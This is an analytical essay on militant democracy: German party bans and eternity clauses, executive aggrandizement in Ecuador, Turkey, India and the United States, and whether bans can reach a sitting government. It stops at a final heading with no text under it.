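# Militant democracy against incumbent governments and AI-enabled consolidation of power

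## Militant democracy, its tools, and executive aggrandizement

Militant democracy is the doctrine that a democracy may restrict political rights in advance to stop those who would abolish it. Its best-known tools are legal: party bans, which dissolve a party or keep it off the ballot; bans on other associations; stripping individuals of political rights; and eternity clauses, which protect certain constitutional principles from amendment by any majority. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, contains all four and became the model for the doctrine.

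Militant democracy was aimed at parties that were trying to gain power. Since the end of the Cold War, many democracies have instead decayed after a party won a fair election and used its office to weaken the courts, legislatures and news media that could restrain it, usually by lawful steps. Political scientists call this executive aggrandizement. Critics of militant democracy say that its tools, which were designed for use against challengers, do little against an incumbent. A government may also gain lasting power over others by handing officials' work to AI systems, or a firm may gain it by controlling AI systems that the government needs. It is unclear whether a doctrine about parties and constitutional amendments can help against either.

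### What Loewenstein proposed

Karl Loewenstein, a German jurist and political scientist who had emigrated, published "Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights" in two parts in the *American Political Science Review* in 1937. Fascist parties were growing across Europe. They used the freedoms of speech and association, and the general tolerance of democratic states, to spread their ideas and widen their influence, and Loewenstein expected them to take power the same way. He regarded fascism more as a technique for gaining power than as a body of ideas, and he wanted democracies to fight it as a technique. *Against Militant Democracy* (Kouroutakis 2025) quotes his call for every possible effort to rescue democracy, "even at the risk and cost of violating fundamental principles". The second part of Loewenstein's article surveyed measures against extreme parties in eleven countries, from France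 and Belgium to Finland and Czechoslovakia, so he was to some extent naming and justifying what governments already did.

Loewenstein had already argued the core of this view in 1931, at a meeting of German constitutional lawyers in Halle. He said that the state has a duty to preserve itself, and that parties which reject parliamentary government in both program and deed should lose the use of parliament altogether. The legal scholar Horst Dreier quotes the remark in an article for the magazine zur debatte (2024), alongside Joseph Goebbels's boast in 1928 that the Nazis were entering the Reichstag, the national parliament, to arm themselves from democracy's own arsenal. Loewenstein's remedy is for parties in the position the Nazis held in 1931, with seats in parliament but not yet in government.

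The Weimar Republic, Germany's democracy between the wars, had more means of defending itself than is often assumed. Several German states banned the Nazi party in 1922, and a national ban followed its failed putsch in Munich in 1923. But the authorities applied bans unevenly. The states mostly took the lead, and a party banned in Prussia could move its activities to Bavaria. If this account is right, Weimar's problem was at least partly a lack of will to enforce its existing laws, and better laws would have solved only part of it.

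### The German provisions

The Parliamentary Council, which drafted the Basic Law in 1948 and 1949, took up Loewenstein's reasoning. Carlo Schmid, one of its leading members, told the Council that a democracy must find the courage to be intolerant toward people who want to use democracy to kill it.

Article 21 of Germany's Basic Law protects the freedom to found parties, but it makes a party unconstitutional if its aims or its followers' conduct show that it wants to weaken or remove the "free democratic basic order" or to put the Federal Republic's existence at risk. The free democratic basic order is narrower than the whole constitution and covers human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Only the Federal Constitutional Court can rule that a party is unconstitutional, and a ban requires the votes of two thirds of the judges on the deciding panel.

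Article 9(2) provides for banning associations, as Article 21 does for parties, but through a much less demanding procedure. Under Article 18, individuals who abuse certain basic rights to fight the free democratic basic order forfeit those rights. Article 79(3), the eternity clause, forbids amendments that would affect the federal structure or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Those principles are human dignity, the commitment to human rights, the binding force of the basic rights, democracy, the rule of law, the social state, the republic and federalism.

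Dreier's figures show how differently the four provisions have fared in the 75 years to 2024:

| Provision | Whom it binds | Who decides | Use up to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 21, party ban | Political parties | Federal Constitutional Court | Two bans, in 1952 and 1956 |
| Article 9(2), association ban | Other associations | Federal or state interior ministers, subject to appeal | More than 150 bans |
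| Article 18, forfeiture of rights | Individuals | Federal Constitutional Court | None |
| Article 79(3), eternity clause | The legislature when it amends the constitution | Federal Constitutional Court | No amendment struck down |

The difference in the third column accounts for much of the gap between the first two rows. A minister can ban an association, which must then go to court to undo the ban, whereas the state must persuade a court to ban a party. It is unclear what Article 18 would do, because a person who forfeited a right under the Basic Law might still hold the same right under a state constitution or the European Convention on Human Rights. The commentator Fabian Wittreck put Article 18's net fighting value at close to zero.

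The two banned parties were the Socialist Reich Party, an open successor to the Nazis, and the Communist Party of Germany. In the Communist case, the Court took seriously the objection that a democracy contradicts itself when it bans a competitor instead of leaving the matter to voters. It even asked whether the banning clause might itself be unconstitutional. The Court reasoned that every party seeks influence over the state, but a totalitarian party seeks to seize power and, once it succeeds, must eliminate all other political tendencies. The Basic Law therefore tolerates all political views until they attack a few basic values. Even if one accepts this argument, the danger it describes comes from a party that does not yet hold power.

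Later judgments made the test stricter by requiring a party to take planned action that amounts to preparation for damaging or removing the basic order. Rejecting the constitution's principles, even loudly, is not enough. The party need not commit a crime, because a ban is a preventive measure. Two attempts to ban the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) have failed. The first case collapsed in 2003 because nobody could rule out that staff of the domestic intelligence service had helped to steer the party. In 2017 the Court held that the party's aims were plainly unconstitutional but refused to ban it because it was too weak to put the basic order at risk.

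Many other countries have such rules, including Croatia, Poland, Turkey, Israel and Spain. Some rules apply at registration, before a party exists. Austria, for instance, forbids a party to use the swastika. Kouroutakis calls prohibition the "hard" version of militant democracy and distinguishes it from a "soft" version, in which the state cuts a party's public funding or media access, or punishes its members under ordinary law. Greece took the soft approach with Golden Dawn, a neo-Nazi party that won about 7 percent of the vote and 21 seats in May 2012, because the Greek constitution does not expressly allow the dissolution of parties. Both versions assume that someone other than the extremists holds the government and applies the rules to them.

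### Whom each tool binds

Dreier argues that Germany's party bans and its eternity clause address different people, though quite a few writers treat them as the same thing. Articles 9(2), 18 and 21 are aimed at society, and let the state shut private persons, associations and parties out of political debate. The eternity clause, Article 79(3), binds the state's own legislature when it amends the constitution, and guards against danger from the two federal chambers, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. Dreier therefore reserves the German term for militant democracy, *wehrhafte Demokratie*, for the provisions aimed at society. The wider usage, which counts eternity clauses among the doctrine's tools, is common enough that resisting it would be pedantic, but it can hide the difference in aim.

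The two groups also protect different things. Party bans defend only the free democratic basic order, while the eternity clause also protects the republic, federalism and the social state, none of which is necessary for democracy. For example, France is a unitary state, and several European Union members are monarchies.

Militant democracy therefore does not entirely ignore those in power, since one of its tools, the eternity clause, binds only them. The clause applies whether a legislature damages a protected principle deliberately or by mistake. But it covers only constitutional amendments, not ordinary statutes, budgets or the appointment of loyal judges. According to Dreier, its drafters did not expect it to stop a determined majority, because they knew that no clause can prevent a revolution. They wanted only to ensure that anyone who overturned the constitutional order would have to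 do so openly, without presenting the result as a lawful development of the old one.

That ambition made sense against an enemy who would eventually have to break with the constitution, but it is less clear what it achieves against one who never does.

### Executive aggrandizement

Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, gave the name executive aggrandizement to a process in which elected executives "weaken checks on executive power one by one" through institutional changes that make the opposition less able to challenge the executive's preferences. Executives make these changes legally, often through referendums or newly elected constitutional assemblies, and sometimes through existing courts and legislatures in which their supporters have gained a majority. Bermeo considers the defining feature to be that either people vote on the change or a freely elected official lawfully decrees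 it, so the government can present it as the result of a democratic mandate.

Aggrandizement differs from a coup, in which soldiers or other members of the state elite illegally oust the sitting executive. It also differs from a self-coup, in which an elected leader stays in office but suspends the constitution all at once, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Aggrandizement leaves the executive in place and takes longer. Election-day fraud falsifies the result of a vote, whereas an aggrandizing government may harass the press and rewrite the electoral rules well beforehand, then win an honest count by a large margin. All three of the older methods have become rarer. "Today, only amateurs steal elections on election-day," an election observer remarks in Bermeo's article. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s but only one among democracies between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

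Ecuador under Rafael Correa is a clear example of this sequence. After Correa took office, 82 percent of voters endorsed his proposal for a constitutional assembly. The assembly sent the sitting Congress into permanent recess, took over its lawmaking, and wrote a constitution that about 64 percent of voters approved in 2008. New rules on party licensing, electoral districts and the allocation of seats followed. In 2013 Correa's party won 73 percent of the seats, while its nearest competitor won less than 9 percent. The legislature could amend the constitution with a two-thirds majority, and in December 2015 it voted to abolish presidential term limits. During this period the state also acquired the power to dissolve any citizens' organization that it judged disruptive of the "public peace", which on paper gave the incumbent something close to the power to ban associations.

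In Turkey, the decisive changes were to the courts. A 2010 referendum approved some two dozen constitutional amendments that, among other things, let the president name fourteen of the Constitutional Court's seventeen members. This is an example of capture, which means bringing a nominally independent court or agency under the government's control, usually through appointments. Capture is a particular problem for militant democracy, which would have to rely on a constitutional court to apply most of its tools.

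Even hostile observers conceded that some of the Turkish reforms were partly democratizing, since they displaced military and civilian elites whose democratic record was poor. Bermeo's definition does not settle how to tell aggrandizement from a government that is merely strong or merely reforming. Huq and Ginsburg's *How to Lose a Constitutional Democracy*, a study of the United States prompted by the 2016 election, goes further by distinguishing two ways a democracy can fail. Authoritarian reversion is a rapid and nearly complete collapse, typically through a military coup or the abuse of emergency powers. Constitutional retrogression is slower and consists of substantial decay in three areas at once: competitive elections, the rights of political speech and association, and the rule of law in courts and administration. It builds up from piecemeal changes, any one of which may look innocuous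 or even justified.

The words "at once" are crucial, because retrogression begins when the means of removing a government decay together. Huq and Ginsburg deny that a powerful executive, or a shift from a system centered on the legislature to one centered on the president, is in itself a loss of democracy. Bad or illiberal policies do not suffice either. A government can centralize, spend, deport and deregulate on a vast scale and still be one that voters can remove. This distinction is sensible, but it makes early action hard to justify. If each step may be harmless alone, the government can credibly defend each one, and the pattern becomes clear only after much of the damage is done. Huq and Ginsburg thought the American constitution offered only weak protection against retrogression, and that some of its rules might speed it up.

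### How often it happens

To count cases, researchers have to turn these definitions into measurements. Laebens (2023) does this in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, a working paper that uses data from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem). V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg, asks thousands of country experts to score political institutions year by year. Laebens looks for falling scores, rather than logging individual attacks on courts or newspapers, and consults other sources to find out what caused the decline.

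Laebens defines aggrandizement as an elected leader's attempt to weaken both horizontal accountability (to courts, legislatures and auditors) and vertical accountability (to voters and the opposition) at roughly the same time, without suspending democratic institutions. She argues that a leader who changes only one may be experimenting within democratic bounds, but that attacking both suggests a wish to escape constraint. She measures horizontal accountability with five V-Dem indicators, including purges of judges and the independence of the high court, and vertical accountability with seven, including harassment of journalists and the autonomy of the electoral authority. A country counts as a possible case if at least one indicator in each group has fallen within five years by more than disagreement among V-Dem's experts would explain, using a fairly lenient statistical threshold.

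The search covered 1989 to 2019 and produced 46 episodes of decline. Laebens dropped 13 because the country was not a democracy or had only just become one. She then read press and academic accounts and reports by Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, and concluded that the incumbent's ambition had caused 23 of the remaining declines. She added three leaders whom the indicators had missed, Álvaro Uribe in Colombia, Hipólito Mejía in the Dominican Republic and Andrej Babiš in Czechia, for a total of 26 cases.

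Twenty-two of the 26 cases had ended when Laebens wrote. Six of them, in Venezuela, Turkey, Hungary, Nicaragua, Serbia and Benin, ended in what she calls incumbent takeover, meaning that institutions can no longer be expected to hold the leader to account. In eleven others, the incumbent left office after losing an election (six cases) or reaching the end of a constitutional term (five). In the remaining five, the incumbent left less regularly, through resignation, upheaval or the rebellion of a chosen successor. Laebens concludes that "executive aggrandizement sometimes does cause the demise of democracy", but that it is as likely to end the incumbent's career.

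If elections and term limits remove half of all aggrandizing leaders, less depends on whether militant democracy can reach them. But elections and term limits work mainly in a leader's early years in office. Of the nine leaders who stayed for more than two terms, five achieved a takeover. Leaders who are removed can also return. Laebens counts Donald Trump among the leaders who lost an election, and he returned to the presidency in 2025. She left Poland's outcome open, and the governing Law and Justice party lost power after the 2023 election.

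The proportions are also uncertain. Experts are more likely to lower a score when an attack on institutions has had some success, so the method tends to miss leaders who tried and failed, and the true share of failures may be higher than Laebens reports. She also discusses the criticism that constant talk of democratic decline has made the experts more pessimistic than the facts warrant. She partly guards against this by reading other sources for each case, but country specialists are exposed to the same talk.

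*The would-be autocrats' toolkit* (van Lit and van Ham, 2025) uses a different definition and reaches a different total. It starts from falls of more than 10 percent in V-Dem's index of electoral democracy and finds 53 episodes between 1990 and 2023 in which the incumbent led the decline of a democracy. It then uses published case studies of 44 of these episodes to catalog more than 400 distinct actions that country specialists blamed for the decline. The actions fall into seven groups: evasion, manipulation, infiltration, duplication, restriction, prohibition and delegitimation. Infiltration, for example, includes packing a court or an electoral commission with loyalists. Only some of the groups involve forbidding anything, and several require no constitutional change. A legal test that looks for one forbidden act would have to cover many kinds of action.

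V-Dem does not provide a record of events as such, but the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *Democratic Erosion Event Dataset (DEED)* does. It lists 22,507 events related to democratic erosion and autocratic consolidation in 152 countries from 2000 to 2023. Trained coders extract the events from written accounts, mainly student case studies and Freedom House reports. Countries with more case studies tend to show more events, so the totals are not a sound basis for ranking countries. The dataset does not cover 2024 and 2025, which the Democratic Erosion Consortium (2025) planned to add in its next version.

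### How fast it happens

V-Dem's more recent annual report, *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. It finds that 44 countries were becoming less democratic, up from 12 in 2005. These include countries with military takeovers and autocracies that are growing harsher, as well as elected governments that are weakening the checks on their power, so the figure is not a count of executive aggrandizement. The favored methods were media censorship, which had increased in 32 of the 44 countries, and repression of civil society, which had increased in 30.

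V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with civil liberties and checks on the executive. The American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, with most of the fall in 2025. In the report's comparison, a decline of that size took over four years under Viktor Orbán in Hungary, eight under Aleksandar Vučić in Serbia, and about a decade under both Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey. Nord and colleagues consider the American decline the fastest of modern times, and they cite Carrier and Carothers (2025), *U.S. Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, among the observers who share that view. Carrier and Carothers themselves stress that the erosion under Trump has many features in common with other prominent cases and that his approach also has important elements of its own.

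Executive aggrandizement, then, is often slow but need not be. It also does not always stay within the law. Nord and colleagues report that the Trump administration has refused to follow court orders and has cancelled or redirected money that Congress had appropriated. The scores for US elections have held steady, but V-Dem reassesses them only in election years, so the 2025 figures are still based on the 2024 election.

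The index of legislative constraints on the executive fell most steeply, from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year, while the index of judicial constraints fell from 0.90 to 0.84. Congress, with the president's party in the majority, largely stopped questioning and investigating the executive. This required no law or constitutional amendment, so courts had no enactment to review.

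## The argument that these tools cannot reach a sitting government

For a party ban to work, somebody has to recognize the danger and start proceedings, a court has to agree in time, and officials have to carry out the judgment. An incumbent has influence over nearly all of these stages. That is the core of the criticism, and six premises spell it out:

1. Target: the tools look for an organization with anti-democratic aims, whereas an incumbent acts through public offices.
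2. Trigger: the bodies entitled to start proceedings are often the government itself or its majority in parliament.
3. Judge: the government can capture the court that decides.
4. Steps: each measure is lawful and small, and the harm lies in their sum.
5. Timing: the defenses are available before the danger is plain and unusable afterward.
6. Enforcement: the executive must carry out the ruling.

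A ban fails if any one stage fails, so in a particular country the critic may need only one of these premises. The general conclusion that the tools cannot reach any sitting government requires an obstacle that every incumbent can rely on.

### Target

A German ban case depends on a party's aims, its followers' conduct and its chances of success, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's online guide, *Proceedings for the prohibition of a political party*. Those criteria make sense for an organization that is trying to gain state power. But a party already in government can do most of its damage through the powers of office, such as a minister's power to leave a post vacant, a president's power to name a judge, or a parliamentary speaker's power to decide which procedure a bill will follow.

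The political theorist Jan-Werner Müller described this kind of rule in *What Is Populism?* (2016). He argues that populists in power take over the state apparatus, trade public benefits for political support and suppress critics in civil society. They can do much of this openly because they claim that they alone represent the people. Someone can accept this account and still support party bans. Schupmann, in *Militant Democracy and Political Liberalism*, counts Müller among the writers who justify bans as protecting everyone's equal political rights.

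The legal scholar Ahmed Elbasyouny (2026), in *Usual Suspects*, calls the doctrine's fixation on parties "party-centrism" and considers it a flaw. In Elbasyouny's view, moving beyond it would bring other actors under the doctrine and also give them the level of protection that parties already have. Under German law, for example, a party is guaranteed a court hearing before a ban, but other associations are not. If the doctrine extended to officials, they too could insist on an independent court and a high standard of proof. That would be fairer to them but probably slower, which is a disadvantage against a government that moves fast.

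Critics can overstate the first premise. Article 21 contains no exception for parties in office. Because ministers are among a party's adherents, their conduct in government is evidence of what the party seeks, and better evidence than speeches. Turkey's Constitutional Court came close to banning a governing party in 2008. The premise is stronger as a point about the remedy. A German ban dissolves the party and forbids substitute organizations, and the Federal Constitutional Court may also confiscate the party's assets. These measures do not remove the judges and regulators whom the party appointed or repeal the laws it passed.

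### Trigger

Three bodies can ask Germany's Federal Constitutional Court to ban a party: the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the Federal Government. *Party ban* (2017), a notice from the Federal Returning Officer, adds that a state government may apply against a party whose organization is confined to that state. Nobody else can start the process, and a party cannot use it to clear its own name. When the NPD asked for a declaration that it was not unconstitutional, the Court rejected the request because the law provides no such proceeding, according to the Court's *Applications made by the NPD against Bundestag, Bundesrat and Federal Government unsuccessful* (2013).

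A government with a majority in the Bundestag thus controls two of the three national applicants, and it will not apply against itself. The opposition can challenge a statute much more easily. One quarter of the Bundestag's members can submit a law for constitutional review, and so can any state government. An opposition with 30 percent of the seats could therefore challenge every law the governing party passed, but could not ask the Court to review the party itself.

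This premise is weakest for the Bundesrat. Its members represent the state governments, many of which the federal opposition may lead, and it needs 35 of its 69 votes to act. It brought the second case against the NPD alone, after the federal government and the Bundestag decided not to join. So in Germany a party could control the chancellery and still face an application from a body it does not control.

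However, this protection comes from federalism, and Hungary has nothing like it because it has a single chamber and no states. Giving the opposition a right to apply for a ban would close the gap, but any sizable minority could then respond to an election defeat by applying to ban the winner. The German drafters left applications to bodies that normally act by majority, which protects large parties from harassment better than it protects small ones.

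### Judge

The *Law on the Federal Constitutional Court* assigns eight judges to each of the Court's two panels, called Senates. A party ban requires a two-thirds majority, which means six votes, so three judges can block it.

In the first NPD case, three judges held that the unresolved problem of intelligence informants inside the party barred the proceedings, and four disagreed, according to a lecture by Peter Huber, a former judge of the Court (Huber 2025, *Wehrhafte Demokratie*). The three prevailed because every decision against the party needs the same two-thirds majority, and four votes were two short of it.

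An incumbent therefore needs only three friendly judges to be safe from a ban. It would need four to save one of its statutes, since the Court cannot declare a law unconstitutional on a tied vote. Capturing three judges is enough to disable the ban while the Court can still strike down the government's laws.

The judges serve for twelve years. If vacancies came at even intervals, a Senate would lose a judge every eighteen months, and three seats would open in four and a half years, slightly longer than a full term of the Bundestag. But each chamber elects half of the judges by a two-thirds majority, so a government could not normally fill those seats with loyalists alone. Turkey's rules after 2010 lacked this safeguard because they left most appointments to the president.

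The two-thirds rule also protects the opposition. A government would need six loyal judges to ban its rivals, twice as many as it needs to block a ban on itself. Lowering the threshold so that the ban could reach incumbents would also make it easier for them to misuse it.

The third premise is too broad to work as an objection to militant democracy in particular. A captured court will not defend free speech or fair elections either, yet few people conclude that bills of rights are useless against governments. Capture is a reason to protect courts, as Germany tried to do when it recently wrote more of the Constitutional Court's structure into the Basic Law. The party ban is special because so little capture is enough to block it.

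### Steps

*Killing a Constitution with a Thousand Cuts* (Khaitan, 2020) describes in detail how harm accumulated under Narendra Modi's first government in India, from May 2014 to May 2019. Tarunabh Khaitan, a constitutional lawyer, looks at vertical and horizontal accountability, as Laebens does, and adds a "diagonal" kind, a government's need to justify itself to the press, universities and civil society. He finds that the government and its party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), weakened all three, partly by reducing institutions' powers and partly by filling them with party loyalists.

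One sequence of events began after India's 2014 election, when the speaker of the lower house refused to recognize a leader of the opposition. The largest opposition party, Congress, held 44 of the 543 seats, and the attorney general had advised that the speaker did not have to recognize a leader unless a party held a tenth of the seats, or 55. Several commentators doubted that the refusal was lawful. The courts did not rule on it before the parliament's five-year term ended.

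The vacancy directly deprived the opposition of only a salary and some staff, but the leader of the opposition also sits on the panels that appoint several watchdogs, and the government used the vacancy as an excuse to stall appointments. When the Supreme Court allowed appointments to go ahead without an opposition leader, the government had more freedom in making them. It did not fill the post of national anti-corruption ombudsman until the end of its own term. It offered the opposition a non-voting seat on the selection committee for that post, which the invitee declined.

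The upper house of India's parliament, where the BJP lacked a majority, cannot veto a "money bill", a category meant for certain financial matters. The speaker of the lower house decides which bills qualify. In 2016 the speaker certified a bill on the national biometric identity system as a money bill, although its provisions went well beyond finance. The Supreme Court upheld the certification, over a dissent that called it a "fraud on the Constitution".

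The government also used finance legislation to change the rules on political money. In 2014 a court had found both the BJP and Congress liable for accepting illegal foreign donations. Clauses in the finance acts of 2016 and 2018 retrospectively made these donations legal. Another finance act, in 2017, allowed unlimited and anonymous corporate donations through a new instrument called electoral bonds. In the scheme's first financial year the BJP received 2.1 billion rupees, Congress received 50 million and the regional parties received nothing. Khaitan calculates the BJP's share as 97.7 percent of the total. The Supreme Court struck down the bonds in February 2024, after parties had used them to fund one general election campaign.

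Pressure on civil society could look equally routine. The government cancelled the licenses that more than 20,000 nongovernmental organizations needed to receive foreign money. Some had broken the rules, for instance by failing to file accounts. In many other cases, the government used a vague power to cancel licenses in the public interest, and many of those organizations worked on human rights.

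These cases show how one measure can increase the effect of another. A judge reviewing the lack of an opposition leader would see a dispute about a parliamentary rule, and a judge reviewing the money bill would see a question about classification. Like Huq and Ginsburg, Khaitan argues that each step looks harmless alone, especially when earlier governments have committed the same abuses. In his view, this government differed by attacking so many institutions at once. Review of Democracy's *In Conversation with Tarunabh Khaitan* (2022) records his view that in India "the goldsmith is having the last laugh", which reverses a Hindi proverb in which one blow from the blacksmith outdoes a hundred taps by the goldsmith.

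Khaitan's reading can be disputed on several points. He includes an act if one of its probable effects was to strengthen the executive or merge the party with the state, and he does not try to settle whether the official reasons were pretexts. He acknowledges that some items on his list may turn out to be largely legitimate. A skeptic could argue that any energetic government would produce a long list under that rule. The evidence would be stronger if someone had compiled a list for earlier governments in the same way.

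Khaitan also relies on V-Dem's expert scores, which fell during these years. Sanjeev Sanyal and Aakanksha Arora, of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, argued in 2022 that such scores rest on the opinions of a small group of unnamed experts. Their employer had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the reliance on expert opinion is a real weakness.

On a different reading, the constitution matters more than the party. India's central government appoints the governors of the states, and governments of several parties have abused that power. Khaitan concedes that such design flaws made the attacks possible. The executive also used to appoint election commissioners. According to ThePrint, the Supreme Court temporarily gave that power to a committee of the prime minister, the leader of the opposition and the chief justice in early 2023. Parliament passed a law before the end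 of the year that replaced the chief justice with a cabinet minister. If the constitution leaves such powers with whoever governs, the next governing party would still have them after a ban.

The claim that every step was lawful also goes too far. In his multi-country review essay, *Executive aggrandizement in established democracies*, Khaitan denies that widespread illegality is a general mark of aggrandizement, but notes that some leaders have broken the law several times. In India he found plainly illegal violence against journalists and activists. Some attempts at aggrandizement in India also failed. In 2016 the Supreme Court restored two state governments that the central government had dismissed. In 2018 it ordered an immediate confidence vote in Karnataka, where the governor had invited the BJP to govern without a majority, and the BJP lost. The Wire's *The Modi Govt Is Guilty of Killing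 the Constitution* reports Khaitan's later view that Modi's second government took aggrandizement further. In the 2024 election, though, the BJP lost its own majority and had to rely on allies.

Even if Khaitan is right on every point, the fourth premise counts less against party bans than against most other legal remedies. Courts review a particular statute, or apply an eternity clause to a particular amendment. In a ban case, the judges consider the party's aims and its adherents' behavior as a whole, so they can add up the steps and reach a finding like Khaitan's. Proof would be difficult, because they would have to infer a plan to abolish the basic order from dozens of decisions, each with a plausible explanation, and be sure enough of it to dissolve the country's largest party.

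### Timing

In *The paradox of democracy's self-defense*, Giovanni Capoccia, a political scientist at Oxford, argues that democrats have the most means of defense early on, when they have the least reason to use them. If a new government starts to curb the checks on its power, the opposition can filibuster, go to court and protest. If a new extremist party appears, a democratic government can mobilize civil society against it or impose the restrictions of militant democracy. But democrats hold back because they are unsure whether they face a threat at all. By the time events remove that doubt, most of the countermeasures are no longer viable.

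Several things prolong the uncertainty. Governments present their reforms as improvements to democracy, and mix genuinely democratic changes with others that enlarge their own power. Many of the changes are technical, and few voters will be alarmed by a new rule for appointing the head of an agency. Governments also respect formal procedure, which reassures civil servants, soldiers and moderate voters. Experienced politicians can be uncertain too. Capoccia recalls that Democratic leaders in the United States chose to wait and see after Donald Trump's victory in 2016, and that German liberals and centrists reacted in much the same way in February 1933. He adds that he is comparing only the uncertainty around Trump and Hitler, not the two men.

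German law contains a version of the paradox. In 2017 the Federal Constitutional Court declined to ban the NPD because the party was too weak to have a realistic chance of achieving its aims. A party can therefore be banned only once it has some prospect of success, and the case must be brought before the party is strong enough to obstruct it. That period may be short, and nobody can be sure when it begins.

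Saxony-Anhalt, a state in eastern Germany, is a current example. On December 4, 2026, Steinbeis and Richter (2026), in *Buckling Up in Magdeburg*, expected the state parliament to elect Ulrich Siegmund of the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) as head of government the following Tuesday. His party would then control the state's police, education, administration and budget. Opponents of the AfD were already working toward a ban in 2025. A state government has no control over the Constitutional Court, and the federal institutions could still apply for a ban after the AfD takes office in one state, but they would be asking the Court to dissolve a governing party. Saxony-Anhalt also casts four votes in the Bundesrat, so the AfD would gain a small say in one of the three bodies that can apply for a ban.

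Capoccia's paradox has exceptions at both the early and late stages. An early-stage exception is Germany's 2017 constitutional amendment, which lets the Court exclude an anti-constitutional party from public funding even if the party has no prospect of success. The Court first did so in January 2024, when it excluded the NPD, by then renamed Die Heimat, for six years. This works against a party that is open about its aims, but not against the parties that worry Capoccia most, whose intentions are unclear.

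Elections and term limits removed half of the leaders in Laebens's completed cases, so "unusable" is too strong a description of democratic defenses in general at the late stage. This does little to support party bans, but it shows that a democracy can survive failing to act early.

### Enforcement

Even if a court rules against the government, the court depends on other people to carry out the judgment, and many of them work for the executive. The government can openly defy the ruling, or it can comply and then reach the same result by another route.

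In 2018 the Indian government sent the director of the Central Bureau of Investigation, the country's main investigative agency, on indefinite leave, although the law guaranteed him a fixed term. The Supreme Court overturned the decision. Less than 48 hours later, the committee with power over the post removed him by two votes to one, with the prime minister in the majority. In early 2019 the Court criticized the government for leaving vacancies on the commissions that enforce the right to information, and for a bill that would give the government control over the commissioners' pay and tenure. The government enacted the change within months of its reelection. After the Court blocked a reform of judicial appointments in 2015, the government held up nominees it disliked.

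Healthier democracies have milder versions of the problem. Huber complains that German ministers keep exceeding the binding limits that the Constitutional Court's case law places on what they may say about rival parties in an official capacity.

Enforcing a party ban, however, depends only partly on the cabinet. The Court's decision binds Germany's electoral authorities, who do not judge for themselves whether a party is constitutional. If they do their duty, they will keep a banned party off the ballot even if the interior minister does not cooperate. Huber also treats the civil service as one of militant democracy's tools. Officials, soldiers and judges owe active loyalty to the free democratic basic order, and in his view they must, if necessary, uphold the constitution and the law against the leadership of the state.

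This is the most promising answer to the sixth premise because it locates resistance inside the government, but it is also fragile. The Modi government opened senior posts to outside recruits and selected them itself, bypassing the independent commission that normally chooses civil servants. It defended the change as a way to bring in talent, which may have been partly true. A government that chooses its own officials can still order them to obey a court, but it has less reason to fear that they will obey one without its order.

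### The reply that bans should come first

Benjamin Schupmann, a political theorist who defends militant democracy, accepts several of the critics' premises but draws the opposite conclusion. He thinks party bans and eternity clauses serve the same purpose at different times. Bans keep anti-democrats from gaining state power, and eternity clauses void their changes to the constitution if they gain it anyway. He does not expect eternity clauses to be enough, because a party in office can combine ordinary statutes with judicial appointments. Once its loyalists sit on the constitutional court, they can refuse to hear challenges or reject them. He calls the result a "Frankenstate", the legal scholar Kim Lane Scheppele's term for a state made from parts that are each reasonable elsewhere.

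Schupmann sees this as the reason to act before an election puts such a party in office. A ban that cannot dislodge an incumbent was used too late, and its failure does not show whether it would have worked earlier. *Anti-democrats should be prevented from obtaining power*, in the newsletter twentyfourtwo, sets out the three safeguards that Schupmann proposes: unamendable clauses that give fundamental rights priority, restrictions on the political rights of parties that threaten those rights, and a constitutional court independent of the other branches.

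Schupmann also partly answers the problem of recognizing the threat. Most defenders of party bans look for threats to political rights, such as voting and running for office. They could miss a party like Fidesz, Viktor Orbán's party in Hungary, which kept those rights at least formally in place while it restricted speech, weakened the press and undermined the courts. Schupmann wants the doctrine to protect basic liberal rights, including freedom of conscience, freedom of association and the rule of law, which would give the state grounds to act sooner.

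Schupmann takes the justification from the philosopher John Rawls, who imagined representatives agreeing on a society's basic rules without knowing whom they represent. They could not safely favor one group's interests, so they would first secure the rights anyone would need to pursue their own interests. On this view, a majority has no authority to abolish those rights, and the state may restrict the political rights of organizations that seek to abolish them. Schupmann insists that such restrictions should be imposed through a public legal process, with a right of appeal, and should leave people free to live by their beliefs in private. He admits that Rawls drew back from such measures and called democracy's self-defense a practical dilemma that philosophy alone could not resolve.

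This reply is largely convincing as a defense of the design, because Loewenstein did not intend his remedy for use against a sitting government. But it means that democracies must act before the party takes office, when there is the least evidence that the party is a threat. Capoccia points out that Fidesz, Poland's Law and Justice, Israel's Likud and the American Republicans were all considered part of mainstream democratic politics before they took power. Fidesz had governed Hungary from 1998 to 2002, and the BJP had led India's government from 1998 to 2004. Both left office after losing an election.

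Schupmann's wider test might still have caught the BJP. Khaitan describes hostility to Muslims as the party's main political plank, and Schupmann would exclude a party that denies some citizens equal membership. Using the tools before a party takes office avoids the problem of reaching an incumbent, but it lets the current incumbent use them against a challenger. If India had copied Germany's rules, the government entitled to seek a ban in 2013 would have been led by Congress. It would have been asking a court to remove its main national rival a year before an election that the rival was about to win. The request might have been justified, but a government bent on keeping power would have made it too, and Indian voters would have had no way to tell the difference.

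The reply is even weaker when a party changes after it takes office. The BJP's leadership moved the party's veterans onto a powerless advisory council soon after the 2014 victory, and some of them later complained that a handful of people had taken control and destroyed the party's consensual character. A court that had examined the BJP before the election would have examined a somewhat different organization. If the dangerous change comes only after the election, democrats cannot have missed the moment for a ban, because there was no such moment. They would have to rely on the eternity clause and the constitutional court, and Schupmann himself explains how a party in office can get around both.

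He could answer that few countries have tried the full set of safeguards. He lists the constitutions of India, Turkey and Israel among those that adopt militant democracy to some degree, and regards Germany's as the closest to the ideal. But since the Basic Law came into force in 1949, no German federal government has set out to dismantle the checks on its power. Germany's good record is therefore weak evidence of what its tools would do against a government that did.

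## Banning a party that already governs

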